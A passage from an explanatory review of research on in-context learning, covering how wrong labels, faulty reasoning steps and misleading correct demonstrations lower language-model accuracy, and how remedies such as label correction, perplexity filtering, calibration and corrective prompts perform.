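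The same heads also carry correct labels, and models need them to learn what arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" mean. Removing the five heads from GPT-J reduced its accuracy with correct demonstrations only slightly, perhaps because it had already learned something about most of the tasks. A model has no such prior knowledge of arbitrary labels, so removing enough heads to stop it copying wrong labels would also stop it learning from correct ones.

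## Wrong reasoning steps, and correct examples that mislead

Demonstrations for arithmetic and logic problems often show written reasoning steps, called a rationale, before the answer. These chain-of-thought prompts lead the model to write out its own steps before answering. Errors in a demonstration's rationale have different effects from errors in its answer. Recent experiments also show that demonstrations without errors can lower accuracy, so a drop after incorrect demonstrations isn't always due to their errors.

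### Wrong steps and wrong answers

Suppose a demonstration asks: "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 2 pens. How many pens are left?"

| Demonstration | Rationale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 |
| Wrong rationale, right answer | 3 ÷ 4 = 12, then 12 + 2 = 10 | 10 |
| Right rationale, wrong answer | 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 10 | 37 |

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, describe the model's output as the product of two probabilities:

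P(rationale, answer | prompt) = P(rationale | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, rationale)

Demonstrations with wrong reasoning can teach the model to reason badly, while those with sound reasoning but wrong answers can teach it that the answer need not match the steps. Suppose a model reasons correctly 90% of the time and gives the answer its reasoning reached 95% of the time. If bad reasoning never leads to the right answer, its accuracy is about 86%. If wrong answers in the demonstrations make it give the answer it reached only 50% of the time, accuracy falls to 45%, even though its reasoning is as good as before.

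An early result suggested that wrong rationales do little harm. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues found that prompts with invalid reasoning steps kept at least 80% of the performance of prompts with valid ones. The steps' relevance to the question and sensible order mattered more than their validity. The random-label experiments similarly found that demonstrations mainly show the model what an answer should look like.

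A later experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this view of short prompts. They gave models grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, but took the demonstrations from other tasks, such as questions about sports or coin flips. The models still reasoned about the arithmetic. Some of these mismatched prompts worked almost as well as arithmetic demonstrations, and much better than just telling the model to think step by step.

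### From five examples to forty

Yang and colleagues then increased the number of faulty demonstrations to 40. They corrupted either the answer or the rationale and left the other correct.

| Task | Wrong answers | Effect of 40 | Wrong rationales | Effect of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (is the coin still heads up?) | "Yes" and "no" swapped | Steepest decline of the three tasks | "Flipped" becomes "not flipped" | Accuracy fairly stable |
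| Dates | Random dates | Accuracy down by nearly half | Dates moved by 30 days | Accuracy halved |
| GSM8K | Random numbers | Accuracy down by nearly half | Plus and minus swapped, times and divide swapped | Accuracy halved |

Correct and faulty prompts gave almost the same accuracy with only four or five demonstrations, but the differences grew as the prompts got longer. On coin flips, even a model with 8 billion parameters learned to reverse its answers, which is further evidence against the claim that small models can't follow flipped labels.

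Yang and colleagues attribute the steep decline on coin flips to the task having only two possible answers, so the model can learn to swap them. But the wrong coin-flip answers also follow a consistent rule, as flipped labels do, while the wrong dates and numbers are random. A model can't learn a rule from random numbers, though it may learn to ignore its own reasoning when giving the final answer. Adding 1 to every GSM8K answer would show whether a consistent error is also more harmful than a random one when there are many possible answers.

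Wrong rationales probably do little harm on coin flips because every demonstration still pairs the question with the right answer. With only two possible answers, a model may be able to learn this link without using the steps. In GSM8K, it needs the steps to calculate the answer. However, a model that copied the faulty pattern exactly, writing "12 + 2 = 10" in place of "12 - 2 = 10", would still give the right answer. The drop in GSM8K accuracy therefore suggests that the faulty steps disrupt the calculation, or that the model performs the swapped operation and gets 14.

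The 2022 result didn't generalise because it came from short prompts on tasks that models could already partly do. A few examples are enough to show the format, and the method comes from the model's prior. In the Bayesian account, evidence from further faulty examples accumulates until it outweighs the prior. But even in a short prompt, a single wrong example could mislead the model in Jiao and colleagues' operator task, where it had to learn the rule from the prompt.

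Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether accuracy halved relative to a short prompt or to one with 40 correct demonstrations, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much harm the errors caused. The errors probably account for some of it, since the accuracy gap between correct and faulty prompts grew with length. The rest could come from the length of the prompt. GPT-4 also wrote the 40 additional demonstrations, so the longer prompts may differ from the short ones in style.

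### Reasoning models and sound worked examples

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long rationale before it answers, often by rewarding it for answers that a program can check. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether good worked examples help such models. They used three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its written reasoning). The demonstrations were also reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, a search program chose the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000.

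Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the losses were 1% to 5% with one demonstration and 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smallest losses there may amount to one or two problems, and the decline across all five models is stronger evidence than any single figure.

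Unfamiliar style is an unlikely explanation, because the distilled models had been trained on traces of the same kind. Wang and colleagues propose two other causes:

- The model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps or conclusions from it.
- The model fails to pick out the useful method in the demonstration and adapt it to the new question.

Their example of failed adaptation concerns people choosing chairs in a row. The demonstration lists all adjacent pairs to forbid them. The new question allows pairs but forbids three occupied chairs in a row. The model should have adapted the method to groups of three, but it forbade pairs again. With eight people and sixteen chairs, the correct rule allows 2,907 choices of chairs, while forbidding pairs allows only 9.

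Their example of harmful copying is less convincing. The question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After a demonstration that splits the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues present it as a mistake. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the two sums to be a multiple of 11, which here can only be zero. The model would still be wrong if it did not also require the last digit to be even.

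Wang and colleagues describe the demonstrations as high-quality, so the experiment is good evidence that removing errors from worked examples isn't enough to make them useful. But they compared the demonstrations with direct answering, which has a much shorter prompt, so the experiment can't separate the two proposed causes from the effect of length.

### Correct labels on edited sentences

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed their inputs. Their edits are "task preserving", meaning that each edited input still has the right answer for the task. They define a demonstration's usefulness as:

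usefulness = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

A correct demonstration can therefore have negative usefulness. If the error rate is 10% without it and 12% with it, its usefulness is −2 points.

In the sentiment test, the researchers reversed a sentence's meaning and updated its label. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but changing "can" to "can't" makes the label "negative". Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. For comparison, they also replaced the inputs with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives the percentage of original test sentences that each model classified correctly, averaged over 100 runs with different random choices.

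| Model | No demonstrations | 32 original | 32 edited, correct labels | 32 neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
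| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Llama 2 7B loses 43 points with correctly labelled demonstrations. It loses 14 points with neutral facts, so losing relevant examples might explain part of the larger drop, but not most of it. The largest recent models hardly change, but size alone doesn't predict the effect, since Llama 2 70B loses more than Llama 2 13B.

If a model ignored "can't" in these demonstrations, their labels would look flipped, with praise for a wonderful film labeled "negative". Llama 2 7B can handle the negation, since it classifies 93.6% of the edited sentences correctly without demonstrations. But with 32 original demonstrations, its accuracy on the edited sentences falls to 48.0%. The original demonstrations are also correct, so the problem seems to be that the model relies on similar wording even when it is misleading.

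Another test supports this explanation. When Qiu and colleagues made the edited sentences less similar in form to the originals, a small share of edited demonstrations did less harm. They propose that edited demonstrations change what the model infers about both the task and the inputs it will see. If so, edited demonstrations should help when the test sentences are also edited, and they usually did better than original demonstrations in that case. Llama 2 7B rose from 48.0% to 88.7%, and Qwen3.5 9B from 46.1% to 93.9%. But Gemma 4 2B fell from 46.1% to 28.8%, and Qwen3.5 2B from 39.2% to 15.8%. Scores this low suggest that the two models gave reversed answers.

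The effect of position also varied. When 28 of the 32 demonstrations were edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% with the edited ones last and 70.1% with them first. Llama 3.1 8B did better with them last, scoring 92.8%, than with them first, scoring 85.2%. Later examples had more influence in the experiments with changing label rules, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model and kind of prompt.

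Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to logic problems and shuffled the premises, but kept the rationale and answer. With eight such demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% on the hardest problems, slightly below the 53.0% it scored without demonstrations. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, but it scored 56.5% without demonstrations, so the distracting examples still helped. Qwen3.5 27B lost half a percentage point.

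For arithmetic, researchers added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not lose accuracy. But on simple problems, the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 73.5% to 67.1%. The added numbers make the prompt both longer and more distracting, so they isolate the cause less well than changing "can" to "can't".

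### Answering a question from the prompt

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a still larger loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral 3 on competition mathematics problems from the MATH500 dataset. It solved 87.50% with no demonstrations and 68.10% with three worked examples chosen at random from successful attempts at other problems. When a search program chose three examples similar to the question, accuracy fell to 26.50%.

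The retrieved examples came from problems that the model had solved in some attempts and failed in others. These problems were harder, so their solutions were much longer. Zhang and colleagues say the random examples were successful attempts, but they don't say this about the retrieved ones. The fall from 68.10% to 26.50% may therefore be partly due to wrong examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the length of the prompt and to the model confusing the demonstrations with the question.

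| Demonstrations | Average tokens in the prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers that match a demonstration's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.10% | 15.10% of all responses |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.50% | 14.90% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.50% | 64.30% |

Replacing three random examples with three retrieved ones lowered accuracy by 41.6 points and raised the share of copied answers by 49.2 points, enough to account for the whole fall. In most of its wrong responses, the model seems to have answered one of the example questions instead of the one it was asked.

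When the researchers used one retrieved example, the prompt was about as long as with three random examples, and accuracy was almost the same. They take this as evidence that length matters, but the change also removed two other problems whose answers the model could copy. A better test of length would keep one retrieved example and add neutral text until the prompt reached 11,112 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote each of 318 problems to create a demonstration that needed the same solution method. One copy of this demonstration led to higher accuracy than either unrelated demonstrations or none. Repeating it improved accuracy further at first, but with enough copies accuracy fell below every baseline, including no demonstrations. They conclude that length alone can cause the loss. However, they had removed rewritten problems whose final answers matched the originals, so copying the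 demonstration's answer would usually be wrong. Repetition made the prompt longer, but it may also have made the model more likely to copy that answer.

The harm also depends on the model. A Gemma 4 model of similar size solved 67.70% of the problems without examples, 77.90% with random examples and 74.10% with retrieved ones. Without examples, it often failed to put its final answer in the required format, so the examples may have helped by showing the format.

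Copying the answer from a similar example often works in classification, as the earlier tests with similar demonstrations suggested. It rarely works in mathematics, because similar problems usually have different answers even if the same method solves both.

### Separating error from its side effects

If correct demonstrations can lower accuracy, a comparison between wrong demonstrations and none can't show how much of the harm comes from the errors. The total loss has two parts:

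accuracy with none − accuracy with wrong = (accuracy with none − accuracy with correct) + (accuracy with correct − accuracy with wrong)

The last part is the accuracy gap used throughout the label experiments. Suppose a model scores 80% without demonstrations, 60% with 40 correct ones and 45% with 40 wrong ones. It loses 35 points in total, of which 15 come from the errors and the other 20 would be lost even if all the demonstrations were correct.

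An experiment needs correct and wrong versions of the same demonstrations, matched in number, order and length. Researchers also need to check that the correct versions contain no errors. Permuting labels, such as swapping "positive" and "negative", barely changes the prompt's length, so the accuracy gaps for GPT-J and other models are not a result of long prompts. Yang and colleagues' corruption, which swaps arithmetic operators, also preserves length, so it suits this test if the comparison is with 40 correct demonstrations.

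Further checks can distinguish between the other possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Length | Add neutral text to a short prompt until it is as long as the long one |
| Distraction | Use relevant and irrelevant text of the same length |
| Surface copying | Count wrong answers that match an answer in the prompt, and vary how similar the wording is |
| Learning the error | Count answers that follow the false rule |
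| Answer format | Check whether the scoring program misses correct answers in an unexpected form |

It is especially useful to count answers that follow the false rule, as Jiao and colleagues did in their operator task. If the demonstrations swap plus and minus, a model that learns the error should answer 14 to the pen problem, while a model that copies would give the answer to another problem.

The format of a model's answers can distort its score even on a simple classification test. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) gave five models correctly labelled news articles as demonstrations. At first, the scoring program often missed correct labels when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them inside a longer answer. After Dwivedi and Soni fixed this, the model's macro-F1 still fell from 0.907 with no demonstrations to 0.635 with two. But two demonstrations can show at most two of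 the four classes, which could also have influenced the answers. The test used only 200 articles from one dataset, so it is more useful as a warning about scoring than as a measure of how much demonstrations reduce accuracy.

### Errors in the model's own reasoning

Results for wrong steps in demonstrations don't necessarily apply to wrong steps in the model's own rationale, or vice versa. A demonstration contains someone else's solution to another problem, while the rationale concerns the problem the model is solving, so the model can check each step against the question and the steps before it.

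von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested errors of this second kind in nine open reasoning models. They collected correct rationales, cut each one off at five different points and inserted something harmful or irrelevant, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a passage from Wikipedia. The model then continued from there, eight times for each altered rationale. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

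The models almost always recovered, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least reliably. Even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy. Models often recovered by writing a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then correcting the error.

Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning longer, with most models writing 9% to 32% more than in their original rationale. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote nearly five times as much, but it also did so after a correct step from another model, so the error was probably not the main cause.

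Rewording the whole rationale without changing its meaning reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The reworded versions contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that this made the models less likely to check their work. Early rewording also shortened the reasoning by about 60% in most of the models they compared.

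The test probably overstates how well models recover on difficult problems, because it included only problems that every model had already solved. It also doesn't show that reasoning models can resist wrong demonstrations. Extended reasoning didn't prevent errors in Jiao and colleagues' operator task, where a model couldn't identify the wrong demonstration by checking its own arithmetic.

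## Limiting the damage from wrong examples

Developers can correct or replace suspect demonstrations, change how they score the answers, add a warning to the prompt, or train the model differently. Correcting labels before prompting has produced some of the best published results, but it requires a set of labels already known to be right. Remedies that make a model rely less on its demonstrations also make it learn less from correct ones.

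### Correcting labels before prompting

Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, assumed that a developer has a large collection of labelled examples with some errors and a clean subset one tenth its size. They gave up to half of the collection wrong labels, retrieved ten similar examples for each question, and compared five treatments:

1. Correction replaces every label with the prediction of a BERT classifier, a small language model trained on the clean subset.
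2. Weighting adds a note beside each label on whether the classifier's confidence in it is "high" or "low".
3. Reordering puts the least trusted examples first and the most trusted last, where they tend to have more influence.
4. Selection drops examples if the classifier's confidence in the label is below a threshold, such as 0.3.
5. Rectification uses a copy of GPT-2 Large, trained for this purpose, which reads all ten examples with their labels and writes out a corrected list of labels.

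The table shows how the accuracy of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) changed, in percent, when the share of wrong labels rose from zero to half.

| Treatment | Paraphrases (2 classes) | Film reviews (5 classes) | Hate speech (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 → 52.5 | 35.6 → 26.4 | 65.7 → 50.3 |
| Reordering | 52.7 → 34.3 | 36.4 → 29.1 | 69.7 → 58.5 |
| Selection | 44.6 → 32.8 | 34.3 → 32.9 | 61.5 → 57.7 |
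| Rectification | 71.1 → 67.4 | 36.6 → 36.2 | 64.2 → 64.0 |

Rectification also kept accuracy steady as errors increased. Averaged over all error rates, it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 72.0% to 77.2% on paraphrases and from 63.7% to 70.2% on hate speech. Reordering and selection did badly on paraphrases even without added errors, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the classifier's mistakes. GPT-Neo's score of about 33% in a two-class task suggests that the treated prompts pushed it toward the rarer label.

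The classifier can't reliably distinguish a wrong label from an unusual but correct one. It relies on patterns learned from the clean subset, so it could easily reject the label "negative" on an ironic review full of praise. Its predictions were correct 81.9% of the time on paraphrases. If only 10% of the collection's labels are wrong, replacing every label with the classifier's prediction makes the labels less accurate overall.

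Rectification uses more evidence, because GPT-2 is given the existing label and the other nine examples. Even so, with 10% of the labels wrong, 90.3% of the paraphrase labels were correct after rectification, about the same as before. For film reviews the figure was 67.3%, so rectification introduced far more errors than it removed. GPT-Neo's accuracy on the reviews still rose from 33.6% to 36.8%. A likely reason is that GPT-2's errors are milder than random ones. GPT-2 may replace "great" with "good", while a random error can replace it with "terrible".

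### Comparing an example with its neighbours

A classifier is less useful when the answers are free text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, instead used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Wrong answers usually raise it. For example, "Earth" is a less expected answer than "cells" to a question about the smallest unit of an organ. But a correct answer to a hard mathematical question can have a higher perplexity than a wrong answer to an everyday one, so a fixed cut-off would discard correct but difficult examples along with wrong ones.

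Gao and colleagues compare each candidate demonstration only with its nearest neighbours in the collection, which should be about equally difficult. If the candidate's perplexity is in the upper half of this group, they replace it with the nearest neighbour from the lower half. On SCIQ, a set of science questions, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29.31% to 48.06% when 60% of the answers in the collection were irrelevant to their questions.

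The method assumes that most answers in the collection are right, which is not true when 60% are wrong. It can still help as long as wrong answers rank higher in perplexity than correct ones. With a perfect ranking, the half with lower perplexity would be 80% correct, up from 40% for the whole collection. Real rankings are less accurate, especially for plausible errors. The answer "tissues" to the question about organs raises perplexity less than "Earth" does, and a common misconception might not raise it at all.

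The rule also replaces about half of the candidates in a collection without errors, including correct answers with unusual wording. This probably does little harm if the replacement is a similar question with a correct answer.

### Choosing examples with consistent labels

Chen and colleagues change the search for similar examples so that more of the demonstrations it finds have the same label as the question's true answer. They turn each text into a vector V, and average the vectors of each class to get its centre U. Then they move every example toward the centre of its labelled class:

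adjusted example = λV + (1 − λ)U

The question has no label yet, so the method moves it toward the average of all the centres. The eight examples closest to the adjusted question become the demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy on nine datasets, in percent.

| Model | Random examples | Most similar texts | Most similar after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 61.4 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
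| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 67.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4 | 79.8 | 81.1 |

The adjustment adds at most 1.5 points. For Llama 3, Chen and colleagues tried ten values of λ on each dataset and reported the best result, which probably overstates the method's benefit. They fixed λ at 0.7 for the other three models.

The experiments did not include corrupted labels, and the formula suggests that the method would give little protection against them. Suppose that the centre for favourable reviews is at 1 on a line, the centre for unfavourable ones is at −1, and λ is 0.7. A typical favourable question moves from 1 to 0.7. A typical favourable example stays at 1 if it is labelled correctly, but moves to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it is labelled "negative". Both positions are 0.3 away from the question, so the search would not favour the correctly labelled example. A mildly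 favourable question moves from 0.6 to 0.42, which is much closer to the mislabelled example at 0.4 than to the correct one at 1.

The method moves borderline texts with the opposite label away from the typical question. For example, a text at 0.5 labelled "negative" moves to 0.05, while the typical question is at 0.7. But the method treats a mislabelled text and an unusual but correctly labelled one the same way, because it uses only the text and its label. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a second person's judgement.

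### Giving the labels less weight

Calibration and channel scoring change how the model's answers are scored and leave the prompt unchanged. Yoo and colleagues tested both on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. Zhao and colleagues' calibration method made the models less sensitive to wrong labels and generally improved their accuracy with correct labels. Channel scoring also lowered sensitivity and kept accuracy at a similar level. Describing the task in more detail in the prompt had the same effect.

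These remedies probably work for different reasons. Calibration removes a general bias toward one label, so it can undo part of the damage when corruption changes the label frequencies, as happened in the hate speech datasets. The model can still learn how inputs and labels are paired. Channel scoring interferes with that learning if it works by making the model rely more on its prior.

Giving demonstrations less weight protects against wrong examples but also slows learning from correct ones. In the earlier Bayesian example, four wrong examples reversed the answer. If a remedy reduced the evidence in each example from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3, it would take seven wrong examples to reverse it. But a clinic that files bad test results under "positive" would then also need seven examples instead of four to teach the model its convention. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the prior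 favors neither meaning, so giving the demonstrations less weight only slows learning.

Low sensitivity to wrong labels is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works, especially since models that can't do the task also have low sensitivity. A better test would measure accuracy with wrong labels and accuracy on a task the model can learn only from the prompt.

Changes inside the model involve the same trade-off, because removing late layers, as Halawi and colleagues did, or switching off attention heads also removes parts that help the model use correct labels. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) proposes a gentler change, adjusting how sharply attention concentrates on a few positions, and tests it on SCIQ questions with wrong answers, among other cases.

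### Showing the model its mistakes

A prompt can also include wrong answers on purpose, next to their corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, tested this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question using eight ordinary demonstrations.
2. It also predicts the label of each demonstration, using the other seven.
3. A new prompt shows each demonstration's text, the model's prediction and the correct label, followed by the question and the model's first answer. The model then gives a final answer.

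The experiments used 17 classification datasets and four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. When none were wrong, the method did about as well as ordinary demonstrations. When a quarter or more were wrong, it did significantly worse, and the gap grew with the number of corrections. Preliminary tests with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

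Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confuse the model. The model may instead learn the wrong rule from them. If all eight demonstrations replace the first label, the simplest rule that fits them is to always replace it. In a two-class task, a model that followed this rule would drop from 80% accuracy to 20%. Counting how often the final step changes a correct first answer would test this explanation.

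A model with 80% accuracy would normally get one or two of eight predictions wrong, which is close to the 25% condition. Some models did as well in that condition as with ordinary demonstrations, so the steepest losses come from prompts with more corrections than such a model would normally produce. The experiment still gives no reason to add corrections. However, its prompts had no task instructions, and the researchers suggest that corrections may be more useful in tasks with several reasoning steps.

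The experiment also included ordinary prompts with examples that the model had misclassified, shown with their correct labels. These harder examples did not improve performance. A filter that mistakenly discards difficult but correct examples may therefore do little harm to performance, at least in classification.

Marking an answer as wrong gives the model less information than correcting it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Monea and colleagues (2024), who found that models struggled to improve when answers were marked only "correct" or "incorrect". *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024) analyses prompts with several scored answers to the same question and finds that the quality of the scores is critical. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) uses wrong examples only to search for similar correct ones, which it adds as demonstrations.

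### Warning the model

A warning is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't identify the wrong examples. *Intuitive or Dependent* (2023) includes several wordings of such a warning, such as "NOT all examples are right." Another combines a warning that some examples may be wrong with instructions to follow the examples and to give the right answer. These instructions conflict if the model can't tell which examples are wrong.

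The experiments described earlier suggest that warning a model about wrong examples has a limited effect. Kossen and colleagues told models that the labels were flipped, aiming to make them follow those labels rather than ignore them, but this helped only when there were few demonstrations. Wynn and colleagues defined the labels in the prompt, but contradictory demonstrations still lowered accuracy.

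Warning a model that some examples are wrong is more likely to help when the model can check the examples against each other. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) ask models to work out a hidden function from up to 2,048 input-output pairs. In some prompts they warn the model that some pairs are wrong, and in some of those they also say how many. If most pairs fit one function, a model can identify the exceptions. It can't do this when every label is flipped, because the wrong examples all agree with each other.

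### Training with noisy labels

A model that sees wrong labels during training might learn to trust labels less. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested this on small transformers that learned to predict numbers instead of words. Each input x is a list of 20 numbers, and its label is:

y = w · x + noise

The weights w are different for every prompt, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the training labels, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 1, then tested the models on prompts with various amounts of noise. When the noise in the prompt was above about 0.5, models trained with substantial noise did clearly better than models trained with little or none. With less noise in the prompt, training noise made little difference to the two larger models, but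 it noticeably reduced the accuracy of the smallest, which had three layers.

These errors are mild compared with a flipped label. Without noise, the labels have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, and even the strongest noise is less than a quarter of that. The models were also less robust to errors that affected only some of the labels, which is closer to what happens in a mislabelled collection. They tolerated a standard deviation of 0.22 for this noise, compared with 0.45 for normally distributed noise.

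Training with random noise should do little against a consistent false rule. Suppose there is a single weight, with a prior variance of 1, and every input is 1. The best estimate of the weight from n demonstrations is:

estimate = average label × n / (n + noise variance)

With four demonstrations, an average label of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the estimate is 1.6 instead of 2. If every label has the wrong sign, the estimate is −1.6, so the model still follows the false rule. With 100 such demonstrations, the estimate is −1.98.

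Other kinds of training can change how much a language model relies on the labels in its examples. MetaICL reduced this reliance in tests by Min and colleagues, and symbol tuning can increase it. Neither method involved adding wrong labels to the training data, so these results don't show whether Cheng and colleagues' method would work on text.

### Which remedies suit recent models

The results above for label correction, perplexity ranking, label-consistent selection, calibration, channel scoring and corrective demonstrations come from language models released in 2024 or earlier. Jiao and colleagues' head-masking tests included Qwen3, a model family from 2025, but the gains were mostly small. None of these results is good evidence of how much any of the remedies would help a frontier model of 2026.

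They also require different kinds of access to the model. Calibration needs the probabilities of the labels, channel scoring needs the probability of the whole input, and removing layers or heads requires control over the model's internal computation. A developer who receives only text from a model can still correct the examples, choose different ones or reword the prompt. But even a perfect filter for wrong labels would not remove demonstrations like those of Qiu and colleagues, which lowered accuracy although every label was correct.
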